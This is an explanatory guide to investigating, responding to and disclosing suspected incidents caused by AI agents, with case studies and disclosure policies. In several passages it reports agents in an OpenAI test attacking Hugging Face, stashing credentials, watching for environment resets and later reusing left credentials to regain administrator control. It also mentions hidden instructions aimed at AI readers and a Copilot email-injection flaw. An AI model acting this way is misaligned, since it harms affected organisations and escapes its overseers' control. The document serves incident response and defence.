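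A log can also contain text written to mislead the model reading it. Li cites an analysis that found hidden instructions aimed at AI models in 2.6% of Moltbook's content. A model reading such material should have no internet access, no passwords and no ability to change the originals. Asking another developer's model for a second opinion is more useful than asking the first model again, but the two may still miss some of the same things. The model under suspicion is the worst choice for either the first reading or the second opinion.

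### What a full investigation needs

Careful checking can establish that something happened, but usually not why an agent did it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into three groups: how the developer built the system (e.g. its training data), the circumstances (e.g. a web page with hidden instructions), and errors by the agent itself (e.g. misreading a request). Telling these apart takes three kinds of information.

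| Information | What it can settle | What an outsider can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: instructions, outside text the agent read, its reasoning and its actions | What set the agent off, and where it went wrong | Their own conversations, and traces on public pages |
| System documents and access: training methods, recent changes, settings, the same version of the model | Whether a change by the developer was to blame, and whether the behaviour happens again | Published documentation and, for a public product, ordinary use of it |
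| Tool information: accounts, permissions, errors, the state of each tool before and after | Whether the agent chose badly or a tool failed | Public manuals and their own account settings |

An outsider can't obtain the agent's raw reasoning, the developer's internal logs and change records, or an unreleased model unless the developer hands them over, a court orders it or somebody leaks them. For example, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot let a specially written email extract data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the email's hidden command for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. These two failures might need different repairs.

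The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, which could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR's reviewers spoke to staff but could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was not available to its own researchers either.

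Time limits on stored records are a more ordinary obstacle. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Some business customers had agreements that required developers to keep nothing. An outsider who spends six weeks perfecting a case may find that the developer has already deleted the best evidence. The most useful details to send early are the exact time of the incident and, for a chatbot, the conversation ID, because they let the developer find and preserve the right log.

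### How probing can spoil the evidence

In 2020, the cybersecurity agencies of five countries advised organisations to collect logs and other data first, then limit the damage without alerting the intruder (summarised in Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2020). An outsider can't collect the private logs, so anything they do that alerts the suspect happens before the logs are collected. Even a failed login attempt may appear in the operator's records and give a dishonest operator time to delete evidence. Agents can notice too. Those at OpenAI had set up automated monitoring that told the others when their working environments were reset.

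Messaging an agent also makes the record harder to interpret. If a researcher asks a suspicious account whether it is trying to escape, its next post about escaping may just be an answer to the question, and officials who later read the transcript will have to work out which parts the researcher caused.

Some tests destroy evidence. A deleted file often stays on a disk until new data overwrites it, so every extra test on an affected machine reduces the chance of recovering it. Restarting the machine wipes whatever was only in its memory. Even just reading a site can do harm, because downloading thousands of pages from a small site can push older entries out of a visitor log that keeps only the latest ones. An investigator who has visited a site should give officials the IP address they used and the times of their visits, so that nobody mistakes them for the suspect.

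If a probe seems necessary and the system's owner agrees to it, the investigator should save everything before running it and write down the exact question and the answer that would count against the suspicion. If officials are already involved, they should decide whether to run the probe.

### When to stop checking and report

You can stop checking well before you are certain, because whoever receives the report can often do the next check better. If a mistaken report takes up one hour of a website owner's time and an unreported incident takes up 50, a private report is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real incident is above about 2%. A single positive check, which puts the chance at 16%, is more than enough for a private report. It is far from enough for a public accusation, which can do much more damage than wasting an hour.

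For a report to a developer or an authority, the following findings are normally enough:

- A saved original that somebody else can examine.
- At least one trace that the suspected source probably could not have written itself.
- A specific reason to doubt the likeliest innocent explanation.
- Agreement from a second person who worked from the raw files, if one is available in time.

Someone who finds a working password, sees files disappearing, or learns that logs are about to expire should report it without waiting for more evidence. A researcher should also report once only a developer's transcripts or somebody else's login could answer the remaining questions. The report should include any evidence against the suspicion and say what is still unknown, for example that AI agents probably wrote the posts but that their operator has not been identified.

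If the original page can't be found, or every detail comes from one conversation with a chatbot, there is no incident to report yet. The notes are still worth keeping in case other evidence appears.

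## Acting before officials arrive in an emergency

A person can report an incident properly and still get no answer while the damage continues. Suppose the researcher who found agents on the gardening club's website writes to the club, its hosting company and the developer on a Saturday morning. By the afternoon, the agents are using a password from the site to delete members' files. Fire and ambulance services have long dealt with this kind of problem, because the first people at a disaster are usually those who were already there.

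### Rescuer safety and Good Samaritan laws

First-aid courses teach people to check that a scene is safe before they go in. A rescuer who gets hurt becomes a second casualty and diverts help from the first. In 1986 NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute, warned that more than 60% of people who died in confined spaces, such as tanks and sewers, were would-be rescuers, many of whom had followed a colleague into unbreathable air.

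Someone responding to an AI incident can make the damage worse. A maintainer who opens a suspicious file on a work laptop may expose the passwords to every project they maintain. A company that connects its only clean backup to an affected network may lose the backup too. It is safer to work from a spare machine with none of the responder's accounts on it, and to keep backups disconnected until the intruder is gone.

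Every American state has some version of a Good Samaritan law, which protects people who give reasonable help in an emergency from lawsuits over honest mistakes. The help usually has to be unpaid and the emergency real, and the protection covers ordinary carelessness but not recklessness. It can also be narrower than rescuers expect. In 2004 Lisa Torti pulled a co-worker, Alexandra Van Horn, from a crashed car in Los Angeles because she feared it would explode. Van Horn was left paraplegic and sued Torti, arguing that the rescue had made her injuries worse. In 2008 the California Supreme Court voted four to three to let the lawsuit proceed, reading the state's law as covering only medical help. The legislature extended the law to other kinds of help the next year.

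Lawmakers wrote Good Samaritan laws for emergencies such as bleeding and drowning. The laws mostly block civil suits, so they would do little to protect someone who breaks a computer-misuse statute to stop an attack. They are still a fair guide to judging another person's decision to act. Someone who helped in a real emergency, for no reward and within their competence, deserves some forgiveness for a mistake.

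American courts also apply an older rule that someone who starts a rescue must not leave the victim worse off, for example by sending other helpers away and then giving up. A volunteer who tells a website's owner "I'm dealing with it" and then stops for the night may have broken this rule, because the owner may have stopped looking for other help.

### Incident command and uninvited helpers

In 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people in 13 days, and fire crews from different agencies struggled to work together. The agencies responded by developing the incident command system, which emergency services across the United States now use. Each helper answers to one supervisor, arriving crews check in before doing anything, and a single commander, or a small joint group, sets the priorities. The first qualified person at the scene takes charge without waiting for a senior officer, and hands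 over after a briefing when someone more suitable arrives.

A private group can copy most of this with a shared document. The first person to notice the incident writes down what has happened and who is doing what, and newcomers read it and ask for a task. The group hands the document over when the owner's staff or the police arrive.

Sociologists have studied uninvited disaster volunteers since at least 1957, when Charles Fritz and J. H. Mathewson described how people, messages and supplies converge on a disaster, often faster than anyone can use them. After the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, untrained volunteers reportedly rescued more than 800 people, but more than 100 of the volunteers died. Volunteers can also block roads, duplicate work and need rescuing themselves.

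The Boston Marathon bombing of April 15, 2013, killed three people and injured 264. Spectators helped emergency crews and medical volunteers treat the injured and get them to hospital, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *After Action Report for the Response to the 2013 Boston Marathon Bombings* (2014). Every patient who reached a hospital from the scene survived. Rescuers evacuated the last of the wounded within 22 minutes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After Boston Marathon bombings, coordination then chaos, report says* (2014). The spectators were joining a system that planners had been preparing since January, with medical tents, ambulances and people who knew where each patient should go.

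Four days after the Boston Marathon bombings, more than 2,500 police officers converged on the suburb of Watertown to look for the surviving suspect. Many came without being asked, and nobody was assigned to brief them or give them a role, according to NECN's *Report Released on Boston Marathon Bombings*. When a resident reported that the suspect was hiding in a boat, over 100 officers gathered around it. One fired without authority, and others opened fire because they thought the suspect had shot at them. These officers were trained professionals, so skill is unlikely to make up for a lack of coordination in a group of volunteers.

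### How a researcher stopped WannaCry

On May 12, 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread from computer to computer and disabled hospital systems across Britain. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is a first-hand account of the day by Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who was supposed to be on holiday.

Hutchins returned from lunch at about 2:30 to find a British threat-sharing platform full of reports from hospitals. He got a sample of the malware from another researcher and ran it on an isolated test machine, where it tried to contact a web domain that nobody owned. He promptly registered the domain, a routine step he had taken with several thousand others in the previous year. Researchers point such domains at their own server, called a sinkhole, to count the infected machines, warn their owners and sometimes take control away from the criminals.

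When Hutchins registered the domain, he did not yet know that it worked as an off switch. WannaCry locked a computer's files only if the domain failed to answer, so registering it stopped new infections from doing damage. That evening, one of his employees looked through the code and told him that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Another researcher, Darien Huss, had just announced that it had stopped the malware. Hutchins tested the two claims by running the sample with the domain reachable and then with it blocked. Only the second run locked the files on his test machine.

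Hutchins had some luck. He could have run the same test in a few minutes before registering the domain, by making it appear to answer only on his test machine. But his earlier registrations gave him good reason to expect no harm, and this one changed nothing on anyone else's computer, because the infected machines contacted his server and he did not enter them.

Hutchins also had to keep the domain online, because WannaCry could have begun locking files again if it had stopped answering. His servers came close to their maximum load that afternoon. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made sure nobody mistook his sinkhole for the criminals' equipment, and the FBI and the Shadowserver Foundation, a security nonprofit, helped warn victims outside Britain. Hutchins stressed that he had stopped only one version and that people still had to update their machines.

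Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that registering malware domains is so common that someone was bound to register WannaCry's. Hutchins probably saved a few hours rather than preventing a disaster no one else would have stopped, but a few hours can matter a great deal when a program spreads by itself.

### How Reddit users accused the wrong people

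On the day of the Boston bombing, officials asked the public for photographs and video. Some users of the discussion site Reddit went further and set up a forum to identify the bombers themselves. In The Fiscal Times' *Boston Bombers Caught by Cops, Community, Cameras* (2013), one moderator says he would take thousands of people over "a select few very smart investigators any day".

The forum wrongly named several people, including Salah Barhoun, who was 17, and Sunil Tripathi, the missing student mentioned earlier, who was 22 and had disappeared about a month before. Reddit users thought Tripathi looked like one of the two men in photographs the FBI released on April 18. Some users then believed they had heard his name on a police radio channel. Nobody produced a recording, but journalists repeated the claim, and Reddit users took the journalists' posts as confirmation of their own claim.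 NBC discredited it by reporting the real suspects' names.

Tripathi's family had to suspend the Facebook page they were using to search for him. His sister told the BBC that she got 72 phone calls between 3:00 and 4:30 in the morning (*Reddit apologises for online Boston 'witch hunt'*). Tripathi had nothing to do with the bombing, and the family soon learned that he was dead. Some professional journalists were just as careless. The New York Post put Barhoun and another innocent man on its front page under the headline "Bag Men" (Los Angeles Times, *Boston bombings*, 2013).

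Police officials told reporters that the online theories had also complicated their investigation, and that they had released the photographs partly to protect people the public was wrongly accusing. That night, the two suspects killed a university police officer. It is unclear whether a different decision about the photographs would have prevented the killing, but the false accusations had made the decision harder.

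In *Digilantism*, the criminologist Johnny Nhan and colleagues analysed the forum's posts, some of which drew on real expertise. They concluded that the users neither solved the case nor gave the police significant help. But Scientific American's *Crowdsourcing in Manhunts Can Work* argues that crowds can find people quickly if investigators use them carefully. In Boston, members of the public supplied thousands of tips, and a resident's emergency call led police to the boat. The resident reported what he had seen and left the rest to the police, rather than trying to decide who was guilty and announcing an answer, as the Reddit users did.

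### How the FBI cleaned up other people's servers

In early 2021, hackers used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs organisations' email, to install web shells on thousands of servers. A web shell is a small program that lets an intruder control a server remotely. Microsoft announced the problem and released updates on March 2, and the FBI and CISA published advice on March 10. Many owners removed the web shells themselves, but hundreds remained at the end of the month.

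An FBI agent then asked a federal court in Texas for permission to remove one hacking group's web shells without first telling the owners of the infected servers. In a sworn statement published with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), the agent argued that most of the remaining victims were unlikely to act. The web shells' unusual names made them hard to find, and some owners lacked the technical skill to remove them.

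The FBI planned to copy each web shell as evidence and then use the web shell itself to delete it. It had tested this on its own server and confirmed that no other files or services changed. It had also briefed an outside expert on the code. The warrant allowed the FBI 14 days and did not allow it to copy anything else from the servers or change how they worked. The FBI could wait up to 30 days to tell the owners, so that the hackers would not learn of the operation and change their tools.

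The Justice Department (2021) announced the result on April 13, six weeks after Microsoft's warning. The FBI had removed the web shells but had not repaired the flaws or looked for other malware the hackers might have left. It emailed the owners whose addresses it could find and asked internet providers to pass the message to the rest.

A skilled volunteer could probably have deleted some of the web shells weeks earlier. But the owners would have had no way to tell the volunteer from another intruder, and an untested command might have broken their email. The most useful private contribution was publishing tools and advice, which let thousands of owners fix their own servers.

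### Why the outcomes differed

Official authority explains only part of the difference between these cases. Hutchins had no special powers and did not need any, because anyone could buy the domain he registered. He was also the fastest of the three, so speed alone does not explain what went wrong on Reddit.

Hutchins and the FBI could test whether their action worked, which seems more important. Hutchins learned within minutes that his employee was mistaken. The FBI could see what happened on its own server before it touched anyone else's. The Reddit users had no comparable way to test whether Tripathi was guilty, so they relied on how many people agreed with them.

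The interventions by Hutchins and the FBI were also narrow. If the domain had been irrelevant, Hutchins would have wasted a small fee. The FBI kept a copy of each file it deleted. Reddit's apology, however quick, could not give the Tripathi family back the days they spent answering accusations. Three famous cases can't show how often private intervention succeeds, but the differences between them are a reasonable guide to what to look for in a new case.

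### Whether victims should be allowed to hack back

Hacking back means entering or disabling a system outside one's own network in response to an attack. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, distinguishes it from monitoring and blocking traffic on one's own network, which many organisations do lawfully. Employees of a company that hacked back in the United States could go to federal prison, according to another Lawfare article.

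Supporters of letting victims hack back argue that victims can often watch an intruder in real time, while police may take weeks to respond and can't easily arrest anyone abroad. A victim who reached the intruder's server might be able to delete stolen files before anyone sold them. In July 2026, Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to let the president issue letters of marque, which governments once used to let private ships attack an enemy. *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026) calls the recipients "digital privateers".

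Critics worry about harm to innocent people, disruption of police investigations and further attacks on the original victim, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*. One supporter of an earlier bill told The National (2026) that "people go rogue all the time already", but that is a poor reason to license more people to do so. His better argument was that a licence would give the government a way to regulate what they do.

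In the Hugging Face attack, for example, if the company's staff had broken into the OpenAI server named in the company's records and wiped it, they might have destroyed transcripts that later explained the attack.

Even court-approved action can harm innocent people. In 2014 Microsoft obtained an order to take over domains belonging to No-IP, an internet service that criminals were misusing, and accidentally cut off many of the service's legitimate customers. Microsoft had skilled staff and a judge's permission, which a victim acting alone at night would not have.

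A bill to change the law, the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, was introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 but never reached a floor vote, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum from August, takes a narrower approach, creating a programme in which vetted American companies may act against foreign criminal groups, but only under federal control and with written approval for each operation. The government may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company would forfeit if it broke its contract. A company that finds it has unintentionally targeted a system in the United States must stop and notify the government immediately.

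The programme would have been little use to Hugging Face, because OpenAI is not a foreign criminal group. The programme is also unfinished. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says the memorandum lacks key details, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks how companies will be protected if an approved operation harms a third party. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in mid-October that payment and protections for companies were still unresolved.

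Federal control addresses some of the objections to hacking back but removes much of the speed that made the idea attractive. The case against victims hacking back on their own seems clearly stronger than the case for it, especially when the attack may come from another company's test gone wrong.

In a rare emergency, someone might be able to stop serious harm only by locking a stranger out of their own server. They might plead necessity as a defence, but this generally fails if there was a reasonable lawful alternative, such as asking the hosting company to disconnect the server, which it can usually do. Even if the defence succeeds, they may still have to pay for any damage. In a Minnesota case from 1910, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm. The court thought this prudent, but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage to the dock.

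### A simple test for delay

A rough calculation can help when an intervention is lawful but might go wrong. The person should intervene if

*p* × *e* × *h* × *d* > *q* × *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the incident is real, *e* is the share of the harm that the intervention would prevent, *h* is the harm per day, and *d* is the number of days until officials act. *q* is the chance that the intervention makes things worse, and *c* is the harm it would add in that case.

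Suppose *p* is 0.3, *e* is 0.5 and *h* is $20,000. Each day of waiting then has an expected cost of $3,000. If *q* is 0.1 and *c* is $200,000, the expected cost of intervening is $20,000. Waiting costs as much as intervening after about 6.7 days, so the person should intervene if officials will take longer than that. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Expected harm prevented per day | Break-even delay |
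|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 | 6.7 days |
| *p* = 0.16, as after the single positive check in the earlier example | $1,600 | 12.5 days |
| *p* = 0.62, as after two independent checks | $6,200 | 3.2 days |
| *e* = 0.1, because the agent can easily move elsewhere | $600 | 33 days |
| *h* = $200,000 | $30,000 | 16 hours |
| *q* = 0.01, because someone has tested the step | $3,000 | 16 hours |
| *c* = $2 million | $3,000 | 67 days |

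*d* should be the number of days until somebody else can act, even if that person isn't an official. Officials took 18 days to announce a first step after Hugging Face's disclosure, and a delay that long would easily pass the original test. But if the website's owner will probably answer tomorrow, *d* is about one, and the expected benefit of intervening today is only $3,000.

Delaying action to run a test can also be worthwhile. If one more day of checking would cut *q* from 0.1 to 0.02, it would reduce the expected cost of a mistake by $16,000 while allowing only $3,000 of expected harm. Hutchins's test took minutes, so by the same reasoning it would be worth running before acting even in a much faster emergency.

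The formula assumes that harm accumulates at a steady rate, which is often wrong. If harm starts at $20,000 a day and doubles daily, as it might with a self-spreading program, it totals $140,000 after three days. Intervening is then worthwhile if officials will take three days to arrive, less than half the original figure. If an agent has already copied everything it wanted, the remaining harm may be close to zero, in which case there is no hurry.

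Uncertainty about the inputs can make the answer nearly meaningless. If a person can say only that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.5, *e* between 0.2 and 0.8, *h* between $5,000 and $80,000, *q* between 0.05 and 0.2, and *c* between $100,000 and $400,000, the break-even delay could be anything from about four hours to more than two years. It would be better to look for a smaller step that makes sense across most of that range than to rely on the midpoint of each estimate.

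Catastrophic harms cause a worse problem. Suppose the intervention has a small chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, say by shutting down equipment that hospitals depend on. The break-even delay is about nine years if that chance is one in a thousand but just over three days if it is one in a million, and nobody improvising in an emergency can tell which chance they face.

Someone who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that an agent will cause a $10 billion disaster, and thinks they could halve that chance, will calculate an expected benefit of $5 million from intervening. That would seem to justify almost any action, and a person who is keen to act can always imagine a larger disaster. When lives or vital services may be at stake, it is safer to rule out any step that could itself cause a disaster, call the emergency services or the operator, and take only steps that somebody can quickly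 undo.

The formula also gives equal weight to a dollar of the intervener's money and a dollar of a stranger's. But a person may take risks with their own business that they have no right to take with a hospital. And if several people can intervene, the unilateralist's curse is a reason for each to require a comfortable margin before acting.

### Steps modest enough to take first

Isolating one's own systems is usually the best first step. Disconnecting a machine from the network but leaving it switched on can stop an intruder without erasing the machine's memory. The owner bears most of the cost and can reconnect the machine later. That cost, like the harm from waiting, grows each day, so the length of the official delay doesn't affect whether isolation is worthwhile. With the original figures, isolation is worthwhile if it costs less than $3,000 a day. A shop that would lose $10,000 a day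 might isolate only the affected server, and a hospital should first make sure that no patient depends on the machine.

Several other steps are similarly modest when the person taking them controls the system:

- Cancel exposed passwords and keys and issue new ones, starting with those that give the most access.
- Block the suspicious account or address, and note when the block began.
- Make a website read-only. This would have stopped the agents on the German wiki from posting while keeping the pages, some of which the moderator's deletions destroyed for good.
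- Refuse or postpone a suspicious contribution to a software project, as the maintainer in the British case did.
- Pause one's own AI agents without deleting their files or transcripts.

Developers have especially little excuse for failing to pause a test after a warning. Pausing OpenAI's test after the warning in June would have wasted some computing time and delayed some results, but it might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

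The researcher watching the gardening club's files disappear doesn't control the systems involved but can phone people who do. The hosting company can take the site offline, the club's treasurer may be able to change the password, and the company that issued an exposed key can often cancel it within minutes. If nobody answers, the researcher should keep calling and saving public pages, but should not log in with the password to save the files.

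## What to disclose, to whom and in what order

Each of those phone calls tells somebody that the gardening club has an exposed password. Telling the hosting company helps protect the club, but posting the same facts on social media could bring a dozen new intruders before the treasurer wakes up. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone else cause it. Three of the many hazards it lists cover most of what can go wrong with a report about an AI incident.

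A data hazard comes from specific details that someone could use, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an AI incident, the details might be a working password or the exact steps an agent took to get into a server.

Pointing out information can create an attention hazard even when the information is already public. Attackers have many targets to choose from, so pointing out a promising one saves them a search. A list of forty neglected wikis that anyone can edit contains no secrets, but it would be very useful to someone looking for a place to run a swarm of agents.

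Exposing a victim is closest to what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, in which an enemy becomes more dangerous by learning something. One of his examples is a burglar who knows where we keep our money and when we will be home. Naming a clinic that has not yet repaired its server similarly helps attackers. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack identifies one company only as "Organization 1", although OpenAI's agents had used a customer's account there to store credentials and attack tools.

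Clumsy secrecy can also backfire, because people who notice an attempt to hide something may decide it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Software security researchers have dealt with these hazards for decades. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps people who find software flaws reach the companies that can fix them. Its *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process as repeatedly deciding how to use the information and whom to inform next, until there is nothing more to do and nobody left to tell.

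In a simple case, the finder writes privately to the company, which confirms the flaw and prepares a fix. The two then agree on a date and publish together. If the company doesn't reply or the case is complicated, the finder can ask CERT/CC for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre checks the report, decides whether to accept it, and tries to contact the company. CERT/CC usually shows both sides a draft of its public notice one to two weeks before publication. The finder gives up some control, because CERT/CC has the final say over the coordination and what appears on its own site.

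The finder should mention a deadline in the first message, because one added later can look like a threat made in anger. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, includes a deadline in every report. The table compares the rules in Project Zero's *90+30 policy* with those in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

| Situation | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
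| Normal deadline | 45 days, whether or not a fix exists | 90 days |
| The company fixes the flaw in time | No separate rule | Details follow 30 days after the fix |
| The company needs longer | Negotiable, especially if a technical standard has to change | Up to 14 more days, if a fix is nearly ready |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Sooner, with no set number of days | 7 days, with up to 3 more |

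CERT/CC considers 45 days hard enough for a large organisation to meet, and doubts that a shorter limit would help. It also rejects waiting indefinitely for a fix. In its experience, finders who see no responsible way to disclose a flaw often publish it themselves to force the company to act. Google (2015) also supported deadlines, because skilled attackers often already know about a flaw in an important target by the time Google finds it. Project Zero's extra 30 days give people time to install the fix.

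The two deadlines would have affected recent cases quite differently. As of November 3, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 56 flaws that the team had reported in 2026 and companies had fixed. Half had taken 42 days or less, and the other half would have missed a 45-day deadline. Only three had taken more than 90 days, but another six were past 90 days and still unfixed. The figures leave out unfixed flaws still within the 90 days, so they probably make companies look a little faster than they are.

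A longer deadline also gives other people more time to find the same flaw. If the chance that somebody else finds it is 1% a day, the chance that somebody has found it is 36% after 45 days and 60% after 90. At 3% a day, those figures rise to 75% and 94%. Nobody knows the true rate for a given flaw, but AI models seem to be raising it, which makes long periods of secrecy harder to defend.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report of a flaw within about a week of making it. The announcement names the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the policy for the team, called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He was mainly concerned about delays between one company writing a fix and other companies building it into their products. The early notice alerts those other companies to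 watch for the fix.

In a suspected AI incident, unlike with an ordinary flaw, the harm may already have happened. The seven-day rule for flaws already being exploited is therefore a better guide than the 90-day rule for deciding how soon to tell victims. A developer can usually stop a group of agents within hours, but retraining a model not to repeat the behaviour may take months and may not fully work, so it makes sense to set two deadlines. A finder might give the developer a week to stop the agents and warn those affected, and wait 45 or 90 days before publishing how the agents did it.

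### When one flaw affects many companies

Coordinated disclosure works best when one company makes the product and can fix it. In 2023, researchers showed that the same strings of text could get past the safeguards of chatbots from several companies. They told the companies before publishing, but working out which ones to tell took some effort, and someone with fewer contacts might have told only one.

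*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes to how AI flaws are reported. People who find a flaw would fill in a standard form with details such as the model and version, the time, what happened and which of the developer's policies the behaviour broke. An AI model may misbehave on one attempt and not on the next, so the finder should also state how often the problem appears. Developers would accept reports of all kinds of flaws, including those unrelated to security. A shared coordination centre would send each report to every company it might concern, so the finder would need to submit it only once.

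The third change is the most important and seems furthest from happening. The same group later compared reporting systems and found that recipients still don't pass reports on by default. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and other organisations what would do most for AI security. Better sharing of incident reports and other threat information came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies. Some of the paper's authors sell AI security services, though it discloses this and had independent reviewers.

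Wider sharing makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a report early, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with ten recipients and 45% with thirty. The centre could reduce this risk by testing public models itself and sending the full method only to companies whose models fail. Those tests would miss unreleased models, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so other developers would still need a general warning about what to look for.

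Until such a centre exists, a finder should tell each company separately and list the others in every message. Otherwise, one company may publish a fix that reveals the flaw before the rest are ready.

### Who should hear first

The affected party should nearly always hear first, because it can often protect itself and usually has records worth saving. The order after that depends on the situation.

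| Order | Harm is continuing | The developer may destroy evidence | The developer is unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Affected party | Affected party | Affected party |
| 2 | Developer | Authority | Developer |
| 3 | Other possible victims | Developer | Authority |
| 4 | Authority | Other possible victims | Other possible victims |
| 5 | Public | Public | Public |

If harm is continuing, the first three notices should go out within an hour or so, by phone if possible. They need only give an instruction, such as "cancel this key", and the explanation can wait. The developer comes second because it can stop the agents at their source. Other possible victims come before officials because they can often block an agent in minutes. The warning to these victims should describe what to look for without naming the first victim. The authority should still be told the same day. If a life is in danger,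 the emergency services should be contacted before anyone else.

Sometimes the finder can't identify the victims, for example when anyone might have downloaded a malicious package. The public then needs to know immediately which package it is and how to remove it. An attacker learns little from this information, and the victims can't protect themselves without it.

A finder who fears that the developer will destroy evidence should tell an authority first and ask it to have the records preserved. The finder needs a specific reason for the fear, such as public logs that disappeared after an earlier enquiry. The company's likely embarrassment isn't enough. Routine deletion probably threatens most records more than deliberate destruction does, and it continues while the finder waits.

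It therefore seems sensible to wait no more than two or three working days for the authority. The finder should then write to the developer asking it to keep the relevant records, and send the authority a copy. A company that deletes files after getting a dated request will find it harder to call the deletion routine. Meanwhile, the affected party and its hosting company can save their own logs. A public web archive is suitable only for pages that contain no passwords or private data, since anyone can read the archived copy. If harm is continuing, the finder should tell the developer immediately, because stopping it matters more than preserving a perfect record.

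A developer that is unaware of the incident is usually the best source of information about other victims, because its transcripts may show dozens of affected sites that no outsider could find. The finder can report to an authority on the same day they tell the developer, but usually has to rely on the developer to warn most of the other victims. If the developer has not begun to warn them after a week, the finder should warn those they can identify.

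A warning should not wait until everyone is sure who was responsible. OpenAI, for example, asked Hugging Face to replace exposed credentials before OpenAI had connected its own agents with the attack. A victim that doesn't know whom to tell could send each large developer the same short list of times and internet addresses and ask them to search their records. A public notice, like Hugging Face's, reaches all of them at once but also lets attackers learn of the break-in.

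If the affected party asks the finder to keep quiet, the finder should usually agree to withhold that party's name, at least for a while, but other people at risk still need a warning. A developer that wants more time before disclosure should give a reason and a new date.

### What to publish

A finder who decides to publish does not have to publish everything. Each part of the story carries different risks.

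| Content | Reason to publish | Reason to delay or withhold | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| That an incident happened | Others can check their own systems | It draws attention to a victim who may still be exposed | Publish once the victim has had time to protect itself |
| Which developer was responsible | Victims learn whom to ask | A false accusation is hard to take back | Publish with the evidence, after asking the developer for a reply |
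| Raw logs | Others can check the finding | They may contain personal data, passwords or usable instructions | Publish a cleaned extract and share the rest privately |
| Credentials | Almost none | Anyone can use them | Withhold; tell the owner and whoever issued them |
| Method | Defenders can test and repair their systems | Attackers can copy it | Describe it generally, and add details after a fix or deadline |

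A finder can ask a developer for a reply without giving it an advance copy. If the finder worries that the developer will get its own version out first, they can send it a list of factual questions a day or two before publication. This gives the developer a fair chance to correct mistakes, such as one about its internet addresses, without letting it edit the conclusions.

Raw logs are the hardest to judge because they are often both the best evidence and the most dangerous to release. Von Arx's group could reasonably release its cleaned wiki data, but releasing a log full of working attack commands would have required more caution. In that case, the finder could publish the file's hash and let two or three named experts examine the original. Readers would have to trust those experts, but that is better than trusting only the finder.

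Credentials can be risky to disclose even after the owner cancels them, because people often reuse passwords. The last four characters of a long random key are usually enough for the owner to recognise it, and are of little use to a stranger.

If the finder withholds the method for too long, defenders can't check whether a repair works. OpenAI described its agents' methods in detail 51 days after it first reported one of the flaws to JFrog, the maker of the affected software. By then, the two companies had reproduced the flaws and tested the fixes. A finder without such help from the maker should wait longer before publishing details.

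### Published traces can guide other agents

AI agents can read what investigators publish. On July 19, agents running a different model from the agents behind the Hugging Face attack found credentials and tools that earlier agents had left on an OpenAI server. According to OpenAI, they used them to regain administrator control. This happened inside one company, and it is unclear whether any agent has used an outside researcher's data in the same way. But an agent stuck on a task may search the web for help, and a published log of how other agents solved the same problem would be useful to it.

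A finder can reduce the risk by leaving out instructions that still work and sites that agents can still write to. Supplying raw files on request, instead of posting them as web pages, keeps them out of most searches. Researchers sometimes add a canary string, a unique code that lets developers find a document and exclude it from training data. This works only if developers cooperate, and it does not stop an agent from reading the document while browsing.

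Deleting the original traces protects against other agents but may destroy evidence. OpenAI preserved the files its agents had stored publicly on the outside service, then removed them. A website owner can do the same by taking a private copy and then hiding the page.

### The cost of secrecy about cryptographic weaknesses

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

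There is a good case for withholding the methods. A software company usually needs to understand a flaw to repair it, but here most defenders only need to replace the old algorithms with newer ones designed to withstand quantum computers. According to the companies, the newer algorithms don't share the weaknesses. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, so a 90-day deadline would have exposed almost everyone. CERT/CC allows extra time for this kind of change to a standard.

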